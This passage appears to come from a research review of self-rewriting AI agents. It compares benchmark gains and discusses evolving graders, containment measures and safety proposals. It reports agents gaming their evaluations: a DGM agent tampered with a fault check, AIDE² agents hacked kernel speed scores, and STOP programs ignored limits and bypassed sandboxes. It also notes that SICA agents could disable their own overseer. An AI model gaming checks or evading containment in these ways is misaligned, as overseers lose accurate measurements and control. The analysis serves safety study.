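Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that their theory of a ceiling for frozen models predicts the flip, because a scaffold can improve results only up to the model's limit. That explanation fits awkwardly, because the optimizer's skill changed across the rows of the table while the small model that followed the instructions, and therefore its ceiling, stayed the same.

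*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) supports the view that this skill matters. In its experiments on scaffolds for small models, extra tests and rounds helped only if the improver could diagnose failures well enough to propose good changes. The paper recommends using a strong model as the improver. Giving such a model hand-written advice or examples of successful runs did not consistently help.

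In *MadEvolve* (2026), however, lightweight models produced improvements nearly as often as frontier models. The system used both to revise programs for analysing cosmological data. About 27.9% of the frontier models' revisions improved on the best program so far, compared with 26.3% for the lightweight models. These rates don't measure the size of the improvements, though. The models also worked in the same runs, so a lightweight model may sometimes have refined a program that a frontier model had written. And the programs weren't AI agents, so improving them required no understanding of how an agent fails.

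### What a better model gets from the same scaffold

The transfer experiments keep the scaffold fixed and change the model inside it. The table combines the DGM's results on SWE-bench with those of Mendel Gödel Machine, which evolved its scaffold with Qwen3.6 and then moved it to two DeepSeek models.

| Model running the scaffold | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Share of failures removed |
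|---|---|---|---|
| DGM: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| DGM: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 13% |
| DGM: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 50% |
| Mendel: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (used in the run) | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| Mendel: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 33% |
| Mendel: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 55% |

The evolved scaffolds helped every new model, which supports the claim about transfer. More surprisingly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold but scored 9.5 points higher with the evolved one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five points behind V4-Flash with the starting scaffold and eight ahead with the evolved one. A crude scaffold can evidently hide a better model's ability, and in these cases the better model also gained more from the evolved scaffold.

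A less exciting explanation is that a model may do badly with a scaffold because it handles the tools' format poorly, and an evolved scaffold may remove that mismatch. The pattern also failed to appear on Polyglot, where the DGM's evolved scaffold barely helped either Claude model. In any case, none of the models that received a transferred scaffold had written it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made good use of its predecessor's edits, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it would have made better ones.

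Xue and Yang's main results allow a similar comparison on more benchmarks. GPT-5.5 designed the process and wrote the revisions both times, once for the small Qwen model and once for itself. We calculated the shares here from their scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B: points gained | Share of failures removed | GPT-5.5: points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 8.2 | 25% | 8.6 | 40% |
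| SpreadsheetBench | 3.6 | 5% | 36.4 | 60% |
| OfficeQA | 4.7 | 6% | 14.0 | 34% |
| LiveMath | 34.7 | 50% | 29.8 | 49% |

GPT-5.5 removed a much larger share of its failures on three benchmarks and about the same share on the fourth, even though it started higher on all four. These results suggest that strong models can still gain more than a little from better instructions. But on SpreadsheetBench, where the difference was largest, one easily found correction may account for most of the 36 points. GPT-5.5 used only 6% of the allowance for running tasks there, and SkillOpt reached exactly the same score.

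### When a cheap model does as well

Better models usually cost more to run, so they may lose their advantage when compared at equal cost. While preparing AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues tried several models inside the research agent at its fixed budget per task. The cheap Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly outperformed the more expensive models.

A cheap model has an advantage on a fixed budget because it gets more attempts. Ten dollars buys a hundred attempts at ten cents each, or ten at a dollar each. If the task gives clear feedback, many mediocre attempts may be worth as much as a few good ones. In that case, better models may not even start higher.

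Every agent graded in the main run used Gemini 3 Flash, so the result doesn't rule out that better models gain more from self-editing. Srikanth and colleagues used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 only for the rewriting, where its price mattered less. Their choices suggest that a loop could get stronger as the best models write better changes and as falling prices allow more tests of each change.

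### The same procedure across several models

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran the most relevant kind of experiment, in which six frontier models each edited their own scaffold under the same procedure. Each model diagnosed its own failures and proposed the changes to its prompts, memory, tools and skills, without help from a stronger model.

All six models improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The gains ranged from 5.6 to 9.2 points and averaged 7.3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 began at 83.4% and 84.5%, so even the smallest gain in the study would have removed about a third of their failures. The DGM removed a similar share of its failures, 38%, with a gain of 30 points.

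Self-editing therefore still works with models that are already very good. The experiment can't show whether it works better with them, because all six models were near the frontier. Their largest and smallest gains differ by only about three tasks on this benchmark. Testing this properly would require running the same procedure from the same scaffold with older and weaker models as well.

The other recent evidence comes from comparing self-built scaffolds with human-built ones. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that keeps changing its own code through reviewed updates. They froze a version of it and compared it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same base model for both. On 655 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On GAIA,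 a test for general assistants, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Anthropic's Claude Code 78.8%, again with the same model for both.

Ouroboros also scored 87.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 5, while Claude Code scored 83.8% with Claude Fable 5. Because the models differed, the scaffold may explain little of the lead.

The DGM matched a human-built agent in 2025, and Razzhigaev and colleagues found much the same a year later with far better models. Better models therefore don't seem to have given self-editing a lead over human engineering so far. They may still have sped up self-editing, because engineers also use better models to build Codex and Claude Code, and both approaches could have sped up together.

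### The scaffold's gain next to the model's

In the Mendel experiments, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 68.3% on SWE-bench before any self-editing, on the same 60 tasks the DGM used to screen its agents. This small open model started about 18 points above where the DGM's best agent finished after two weeks of rewriting. Some of the difference may come from the starting scaffolds, but the improvement in models clearly raised scores more than the DGM's rewriting did. Mythos Preview, at 93.9%, could gain only 6 more points.

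Self-editing then added 10 points to Qwen's score. That was a third of the DGM's gain in points, but it removed nearly the same share of the remaining failures. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Qwen went from 50.8% to 93.2%, removing 86% of its failures. The DGM had gone from 14% to 38% on a similar set, removing 28%. The newer model started higher and still gained more, both in points and in share of failures removed. But Mendel Gödel Machine also gives the agent better evidence about its failures by comparing several attempts at once. With the older Huxley-Gödel procedure, which works from one failure at a time, Qwen reached 77.9%, removing 55% of its failures. The procedure therefore accounts for part of Qwen's larger gain, and the model probably accounts for much of the rest.

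Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similarly large effect of the model in a single experiment. Their simple coding agent solved 71% to 75% of tasks by SWE-bench's usual standard with Claude Sonnet and 29% to 38% with the weaker Haiku, depending on the feedback it received. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. They advise practitioners to upgrade the model before adding more agents.

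Better models may also make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. If a model learns to check its own work, an instruction to do so only adds text that the agent has to process on every run. Tan and colleagues planned for this in the version of their system that can retrain its model. After training, the system looks for scaffold entries that the new weights have made redundant, removes them, and keeps the removal if accuracy holds. If a scaffold shrank this way, anyone who measured only how much it adds would think the loop was failing, even if the agent as a whole was getting better.

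This makes it hard to measure whether the loop is scaling. A strong model may gain little because it can no longer improve its scaffold, because it doesn't need the scaffold, or because the benchmark has no failures left to fix. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that SWE-bench Verified, the version used for the DGM, no longer reliably distinguishes between the best coding systems. Repeating the DGM's experiment there with a current model would probably produce a small gain, whichever explanation is correct.

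## Whether the loop can move beyond a fixed benchmark

Once an agent has solved most of its benchmark, the scores offer little guidance for further improvement, and agents with better base models reach that point sooner. To keep improving, the loop would need new things to get better at. Researchers have tried four ways to move beyond a fixed benchmark: letting agents edit the rule for choosing parent agents, giving them harder tasks, improving the graders along with the agents, and leaving the benchmark out of the loop.

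### A test for open-endedness

The DGM's archive comes from research on open-endedness, a term that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined precisely. A system produces a series of things, such as agents, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

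- Novelty: for any t and any T > t, some later item T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning would keep meeting things that are harder to predict. Television static is not novel in this sense, because once viewers know that the pixels are random, no later frame is more surprising than the last. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

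Whether a run is open-ended depends on who is observing it and what they care about. For someone who follows only the benchmark score, a run that has levelled off is no longer open-ended, because the score has become easy to predict. Someone who reads the agents' code might keep finding surprises for longer. An open-ended system also doesn't have to accelerate, because under the definition the surprises can grow by smaller and smaller amounts.

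Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended, although its goal of winning never changed. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, so its opponent got stronger whenever it did. Their other main example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its training drew on 25 billion possible tasks and favoured those it could learn most from. But its new abilities began to plateau after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

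A fixed goal is therefore fine as long as the challenge keeps growing. But a fixed list of coding tasks doesn't get harder as the agents improve. The DGM and hyperagents also have a frozen base model, which resembles AdA's other limit.

### Many kinds of agent, one goal

The DGM's archive makes the system's search more diverse, but every agent takes the same tests, so the benchmark still determines the goal of the search.

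Researchers often use "open-ended" for the first kind of freedom alone. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, apply it to a system that designs optimisation algorithms. One agent edits an algorithm's code, and another edits the instructions that both agents follow. Starting from a naive template, the system produced algorithms that beat human-designed ones in three fields of optimisation. But it scores an algorithm on each minimisation problem with the formula

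score = (f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*)

where f₀ is the starting value, f_T is the best value the algorithm found and f* is the true optimum. If the starting value is 100, the optimum is 0 and the algorithm gets down to 10, it scores 0.9. No algorithm can score above 1, however inventive the search that produced it.

Letting agents edit the rule for choosing parents has the same limitation. When hyperagents rewrote that rule, their versions did no better than the formula people had written. Even a much better rule would still choose agents by their benchmark scores. It could find high-scoring agents faster, but it couldn't select for an ability the benchmark doesn't measure.

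### Harder tasks as the agents improve

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system (RQGM) whose measure of success can change during a run. RQGM combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

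In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the control version, they graded the agents on walking throughout. In the other version, they started with plain walking, then put a progressively larger obstacle in the robot's path. They tested the final agents on jumping, which neither version had used for selection. The agents from the obstacle version averaged 0.365 and the control agents 0.306. All five obstacle runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five control runs.

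With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be chance. Getting past an obstacle also nearly requires a jump, so the obstacle course prepared agents for this test better than plain walking did. The harder tasks came from a curriculum the researchers supplied, not from the agents.

A more independent loop would create its own tests. *Dream-RSI* (2026) describes a system that partly does this. It turns the record of its past discoveries into simulators, where it can try new search strategies quickly and with little compute. It then uses the best strategies to make further discoveries, from which it builds more simulators. This could ease one of the loop's main constraints, the time and compute needed to test strategies, but a simulator built from past discoveries predicts poorly how a strategy will perform in areas the system has not searched.

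### Graders that evolve with the agents

Some skills, such as writing papers, have no benchmark. Records of which papers a conference accepted can be used to test an agent that reviews papers, but not to grade a new paper. The RQGM therefore develops writers and reviewers together and has the reviewers grade the writers.

The system divides a run into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one reviewer grades every writer and can't change. Meanwhile, the system develops rival reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of papers with known decisions. If a rival does better than the current reviewer on the anchor, the rival takes over for the next epoch. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because grades from different reviewers aren't comparable.

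The anchor limits how far the reviewers can drift. If Q is a reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, and the system's estimates of Q are off by at most η, then

Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2η

For example, if the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces. But this guarantee covers only papers like those in the anchor, and evolving writers may produce papers unlike any of them.

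A reviewer from the comparison system, which keeps its graders fixed while writers evolve, accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected for this in the RQGM by collecting the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. The researchers set the standard for a fair reviewer, and the system found a reviewer that met it. That reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds of paper and agreed with 80% of the real decisions. Equal acceptance rates are right only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones, and no human reviewers read the AI-written papers to check.

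Iacob and colleagues compared writers by having four AI reviewers judge the writers' papers. The table shows the share of papers each reviewer accepted, for writers developed at about the same cost.

| AI reviewer | Writer evolved with a fixed grader | Writer evolved by the RQGM |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the hyperagents paper | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the comparison system | 64% | 81% |
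| The RQGM's own reviewer | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The RQGM's writer did better overall, and it still leads when the RQGM's own reviewer is excluded, with an average acceptance rate of 42.0% against 25.7%. But the reviewers accepted anywhere from 2% to 81% of the same writer's papers, so the acceptance rate depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. It's hard to conclude more from this result than that the RQGM's writer is better at satisfying AI reviewers.

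In a similar experiment with olympiad proofs, the result depended on which graders were included. The RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7 from three AI graders, and a human-built prover averaged 4.07. Without the RQGM's own grader, the RQGM's prover averaged 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08.

The evidence is stronger for coding, where tests can check the result. The RQGM added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Its best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the system with fixed evaluation, and the RQGM kept improving after the other system had stopped. The evolved agents' reported scores on DeepSWE are all multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may have only 28 tasks, which would make the lead two tasks. On Polyglot, the lead was under two points, though the RQGM needed fewer tokens.

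### Choosing edits without a benchmark

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, took the benchmark out of the loop. Their system, ELITE, has a frozen base model decide which changes to keep by reading the code. Each round has five steps:

1. The model looks for weaknesses in the current agent's code and proposes several different improvements.
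2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of that agent.
3. Simple automatic checks discard copies that don't run or that lack required functions.
4. The model compares the remaining copies, works out which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes a compatible set of them into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, including a trial of its main steps and its use of tools.

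None of the agents attempts a benchmark task until the run ends. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, each less than two tasks ahead of ELITE. ELITE took about a ninth as long as the DGM and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

This result weakens the claim that the DGM's agents learn a great deal from their scores. If a model can choose about equally good edits just by reading them, it probably knew most of what makes a good coding scaffold before the run began. That supports the bounded-search reading. The result also gives some support to the feedback-loop reading, because a loop that doesn't need a benchmark could run in areas where nobody has built one.

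The loop may not work there, however. Language models have read a lot of code and advice about coding agents, so their judgement should be unusually good in this area. Ren and colleagues also needed a benchmark to know that ELITE had worked. If a round made the agent worse without breaking it, nothing in the loop would detect the damage. Automatic checks matter even for coding, since performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks that filter out invalid copies.

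### Something must still define "better"

Each of these methods replaces one fixed standard with another:

| Method | What can change | What still defines "better" |
|---|---|---|
| Editable selection | Which agents become parents | The original tasks and grading |
| Harder tasks | How difficult the tasks are | The kind of task, and the researchers' plan for making it harder |
| Evolving graders | The AI that grades the work | The anchor, and the researchers' rules for replacing a grader |
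| No benchmark in the loop | Which edits go into the next agent | The frozen model's opinion of code, and automatic checks |

The RQGM replaces a fixed test of writers with a fixed test of reviewers. This helps because people can often recognise good work they couldn't produce. But this anchor has the same flaw as the hyperagents' paper-review test, since it rewards agreement with past decisions. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor may limit how good a grader can become. They hope extra objectives, such as rejecting papers that fooled earlier graders, will overcome this limit. So far, people have chosen those objectives as well.

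Removing the fixed benchmark would be risky. Suppose a system could edit its writer and reviewer freely, and the only measure of success was how many papers the reviewer accepted. The easiest way to raise that number would be to make the reviewer more lenient. The reviewer could also drift without deliberate cheating. If it gave slightly higher scores to papers with long introductions, writers would learn to produce them, and later reviewers that learned from those papers might favor long introductions even more.

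Science also lacks a perfect judge of good research, but it still makes progress, partly because theorists have to test their theories with experiments whose results they don't control. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that an open-ended AI would have to create and refute its own explanations using some source of evidence. A loop with such a source might not need anyone to specify its final goal, but it would still need evidence that it couldn't rewrite.

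### Reward hacking in the DGM and AIDE²

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The DGM produced a clear case in a side experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues asked it to reduce a fault in its agents' behaviour and scored the agents with an automatic check for that fault. One agent got a perfect score by interfering with the check, and the fault remained. An agent can therefore defeat its own evaluation when its code includes something the evaluation depends on.

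In AIDE², this problem lessened the longer the loop optimised a score, although one would expect it to get worse, since each round is another chance to find and keep a trick. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing GPU kernels, small programs that carry out part of a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. No tasks of this kind were used to select the agents. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

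By this measure, the starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases. The rate fell to 39% for the agent from step 47, the same as for Weco's human-built agent, and to 32% for the final agent.

Hacking probably fell because AIDE² selects agents by their private scores. An agent that exploits quirks in the public score will submit solutions that do badly on the private one, so the loop will tend to reject it. The final agent also adds a reminder to its prompts that solutions will be judged on hidden data and that robust ones are better. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced the hacking.

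Selecting agents by a private score can make them less likely to game the score they can see, so optimising a score doesn't always make gaming worse. The experiment didn't test whether agents would game the private score itself, which is closer to what happened in the DGM.

The fall is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, because it is a change from about 21 cases to 12, all from one run of AIDE². The test can't distinguish cheating from honest failure, since a kernel that is fast by itself may perform poorly in a full program for ordinary technical reasons. A rate of 32% is still high for an agent whose results a laboratory would want to rely on.

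### Agents on open-ended research questions

A loop that improved AI research in general would have to work on questions that have no automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026), which Salvaggio cites, tested agents on two such questions from unpublished papers. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

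The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for language-model use, and separate funds for computing. They handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But they gave the agents' finished papers scores of 2 and 1 on a conference's six-point scale, both clear rejections.

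The agents gave up on good ideas too early. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped them when the results were poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that the kind of solution it had been looking for did not exist, although it had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

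The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Because they made poor use of feedback that was roughly right, a better reviewer alone might not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But with only two papers, both bad, they couldn't determine whether theirs could tell good papers from bad or simply rejected everything.

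No significant reward hacking was found, and the agents generally abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. These agents had less incentive to cheat than the DGM's agents, though they knew reviewers would grade their papers.

Another part of the study is closer to self-rewriting. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the research agent's scaffold. It read too much into a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the underlying problems. This was one attempt, with no loop to test edits and discard bad ones. Still, it suggests that models' skill at improving coding scaffolds may not carry over to scaffolds for open-ended research.

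The study has serious limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and each agent had to produce a paper even if it had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores were so low that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain them.

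### Have newer models changed the result?

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real data set, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It otherwise failed in much the same way, though it made the opposite mistake with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers plan further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The original study didn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

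Other evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models proposed small experiments based on recent papers and predicted the results. AI judges often rated the proposals sound, valuable and new. But the agents' predictions after their own reading and searching were not measurably better than those of the same model given only the original paper and the experiment plans. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and produced five papers, which had fully reproducible numbers but got low marks for novelty. Most of the important criticisms were about interpretation. One agent, for example, tested a correction on data that had little to correct. The agents responded to reviews by adding experiments they had left out, which is better than adding caveats, but nobody reviewed the final versions.

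Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. This agrees with Kirgis and colleagues, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate its product's abilities. But a model that falls well short of replacing researchers can still write a publishable paper.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns against relying on any of these results for long, because an older model's score on a research test is a poor guide to a newer model's. This is a good reason to treat the August rejections as a record of what mid-2026 models could do. The warning isn't evidence that newer models would pass, and models such as GPT-6 Astra have yet to take this test.

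It's also unclear how much open-ended research an intelligence explosion would need. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to speed up narrow work with clear measures of success, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Economic models of an explosion give some reason to doubt that conclusion, because efficiency is the quantity that has to keep doubling in those models. Efficiency is a fixed objective that a computer can measure, and unlike a pass rate, it isn't close to a ceiling. Like AlphaGo, a loop might therefore improve a great deal without inventing a new goal, as long as the next gain in efficiency didn't depend on the kind of idea that the agents in August gave up on after a few hours.

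## How the authors frame safety and contain their agents

A self-rewriting agent runs code that nobody has read and uses it to write more. Developers have to decide what the code may access and who checks it. Their papers differ widely in how much they report about these decisions.

The table covers only the main text of each paper. A measure marked "not reported" does not appear there, but the researchers may still have used it or described it in an appendix.

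| Measure | STOP | SICA | DGM | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | Sandbox during scoring | Not reported | Sandboxes | Isolated containers with a restricted workspace | Not reported |
| Network limits | Not reported | Not reported | Limited access | No general outside access | Not reported |
| Time and compute limits | Budgets for model calls, scoring and running time | Five minutes and a cost limit per problem | Strict time and resource limits | Time, memory and compute limits | Fixed dollars per task |
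| Logging | Not reported | Record of every event | Archive of all code changes, with full logs | All prompts, tool calls, edits and results | Not reported |
| Human oversight | Not reported | Web interface for people, plus an AI overseer | Monitoring of scores and code changes | Throughout, without details | Not reported |
| Hidden tests | New problems for the final score | Not reported | Hidden from the agents, but not from the model that diagnoses their failures | Separate tasks for the final score | Private scores, plus held-out benchmarks |
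| Fixed selection rule | No: the editable improver picks the winner | Fixed formula | Fixed formula | Fixed formula in the main experiments | Always the best grade |
| Release of code | Not reported | Yes | Yes, with logs | Yes, with logs | Not reported |

The hyperagents paper reports the most about containment and the AIDE² paper the least, even though AIDE²'s agents do AI research. Srikanth and colleagues do report fixed budgets and private scores, but these also make the results more trustworthy, so they would belong in the paper even without safety concerns.

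### What the measures protect against

A sandbox limits which files, programs and connections code can access. If an agent runs a command that deletes everything it can find, the sandbox protects the rest of the server and the researchers lose only the agent's workspace.

But isolation limits only the damage that code can do while it runs in the sandbox. It doesn't show that an edit the loop accepted is benign. For example, an edit might make an agent handle passwords insecurely. The agent could pass every test in a sandbox that contains no passwords, and the fault would matter only once someone used the agent for real work. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by not deploying the DGM's agents in real software development, but anyone who wants a better coding agent will eventually want to use it outside the sandbox.

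Network limits make it harder for an agent to contact outside systems or send them data, but they can't cut these agents off completely, because the base models run on other companies' servers. Hyperagents could also install software from a mirror, a copy of common public packages, so their isolation depends partly on those packages being safe.

Limits on time and spending stop runaway processes only if something outside the agent enforces them. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the budget limits in STOP in 2023, most of the generated programs obeyed them at first, but programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver favoured those. Under 1% of programs also bypassed the sandbox, and a written warning did not reduce that share. A loop that selects for high scores will also select for breaking rules whenever that raises the score, so none of this requires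 malice.

SICA has the most elaborate monitoring. People can follow every action in a web interface, and a language model called the overseer checks the agent's record every 30 seconds by default. The overseer can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, stop it. Its standard instructions are mostly about wasted effort, such as getting stuck in a loop, though Robeyns and colleagues note that users could tell it to watch for other behaviour. But the agent can edit the overseer along with the rest of its code, so a bad edit could disable the monitoring.

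Logs help only if someone reads them, and these experiments ran slowly enough for a person to do so. The DGM produced 80 agents in two weeks, or fewer than six a day, and AIDE² proposed about twelve rewrites a day. Yet none of the five papers reports that a person had to approve an edit before the next round built on it.

Hidden tests and fixed selection rules protect the measurement, because without them an agent might learn the answers or change the criteria for success. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues concede that hiding the final test doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used during the run.

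These measures also do nothing about behaviour that no test scores. Suppose an edit makes an agent do something harmful on one task in a hundred. The chance that nothing goes wrong on a 60-task test is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the edit would more often than not get through without a single incident. Even if an incident occurred, the agent would lose no points unless it also failed the task.

The agent must also be unable to change the grader. SICA defines two of its benchmarks inside the agent's own codebase, and the main text mentions no barrier that kept the agent from editing them. An AIDE² agent patched a broken scoring script, but an agent that can edit the script may also be able to inflate its own score.

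Releasing the code lets outsiders check the results and search the logs for behaviour that the researchers missed. It also lets anyone run the loop with a stronger model and no sandbox. Zhang and colleagues planned to release the DGM without anything that grants elevated access to a computer, and with sandboxing on by default. The default protects users from accidents unless they turn it off.

### Safe now, but perhaps not later

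The authors justify their experiments mainly by pointing to the limits of their systems. Zelikman and colleagues argue that STOP did not enable additional misuse, because it left the base model unchanged and produced scaffolds no better than those experts built by hand. Zhang and colleagues write that the DGM operates "within safe research boundaries" because current models are limited and safeguards such as sandboxing work. Zhang's team also found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the DGM's agents.

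They are much less reassuring about the future. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next, and the code could become too complicated for people to understand. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues add that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible".

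A system can be safe today and potentially dangerous later, so the papers' reassurance and warning are consistent. But the reassurance depends on the loop's present limits, and the warning depends on the loop outgrowing them. The papers give no score or other measurable sign of when the reassurance would stop applying. Robeyns and colleagues come closest. They expect higher risks if a system also updates its model's weights, and say that observing the system would then clearly not be enough. One of their reasons is that a model with fixed weights would find it harder, though not impossible, to hide messages in its written reasoning.

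Some of the reassurance no longer holds. STOP's scaffolds may have been no better than experts' own, but the DGM's best agent matched an expert-built one in 2025, and AIDE² clearly beat one on programming contests in 2026. The DGM paper's point about the limits of current models dates from when its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and anyone can now run the released code with a far more capable model. AI companies, including OpenAI, also had containment failures in 2026, with models much stronger than the DGM's.

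How much the warning matters depends partly on which reading of these systems is right. If they are doing a bounded search, rewriting a scaffold will not by itself produce an agent that keeps outpacing its overseers, but the loop still isn't harmless, because a scaffold that brings out everything a very capable model can do makes a very capable agent. If they are in a feedback loop, the sandbox must also contain agents more capable than any its designers could test it on.

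The researchers' plans weaken this reassurance further. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator and the selection rule fixed partly for safety. They then propose, as future work, letting the system change its search procedure, evaluation, execution environment (which includes the sandbox) and eventually hardware. They make their hopes for such systems conditional on solving the safety problems first, but they don't explain how an agent could safely edit its own containment.

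Zelikman and colleagues' better argument for doing the experiments at all is that they would rather see problems with GPT-4 in simple settings than with stronger models in real use. STOP supports this, since it showed GPT-4 disregarding limits that nobody enforced. The argument works only if researchers look for such problems and publish what they find. It also gives little assurance about later models. The researchers describe the ways GPT-4 disregarded the sandbox as simplistic and easy to detect, and a stronger model's might not be.

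### Using the loop to improve safety

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that self-improvement could make agents safer. They propose that a DGM could discover better internal safeguards or make itself more transparent if its score rewarded those properties. They also suggest building in Constitutional AI, in which a model follows a written set of principles. It would be difficult to get the system to keep the principles as it rewrote itself, so they propose a part that the agent can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

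That last proposal is sensible, but it keeps part of the outer loop fixed, so its safety comes from what the system cannot improve. Optimising for safety directly is more ambitious, but it needs a score for safety, and agents can game that score like any other. One agent did so in the DGM's own trial of the idea.

Robeyns and colleagues suggest using safety tests as a gate, so that an agent must pass them before it may modify the next one. They did not try this with SICA. A gate should create less pressure to cheat than a score that agents must maximise, because an agent gains nothing by doing better than a pass. But the loop gives faulty edits many chances to get through. Suppose that one edit in ten is unsafe and that the gate catches 95% of unsafe edits. Each round then has a 0.5% chance of letting one through, and over 80 rounds the chance of at least one is

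1 − 0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 0.33

Later agents could inherit that edit. A gate would therefore be more useful if researchers also retested old agents whenever they improved the tests, and removed the descendants of any that failed. The DGM's archive would make this fairly easy, because it records which agent came from which.

### Improving AI together with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) reject the goal of autonomous self-improvement. They argue that researchers should instead build AI specifically to do research with people, because removing people from the loop is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence. Both work at Meta's AI research lab, and Foerster also co-wrote the hyperagents paper.

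They call this co-improvement. Laboratories would create benchmarks for how well a model collaborates on research, then train models to do better on them, as they have for coding. The skills would cover the whole research process, from choosing a problem and designing experiments to analysing errors. People and AI would develop safety methods together in the same way. People would also learn from the work, so that human understanding grew along with AI's abilities.

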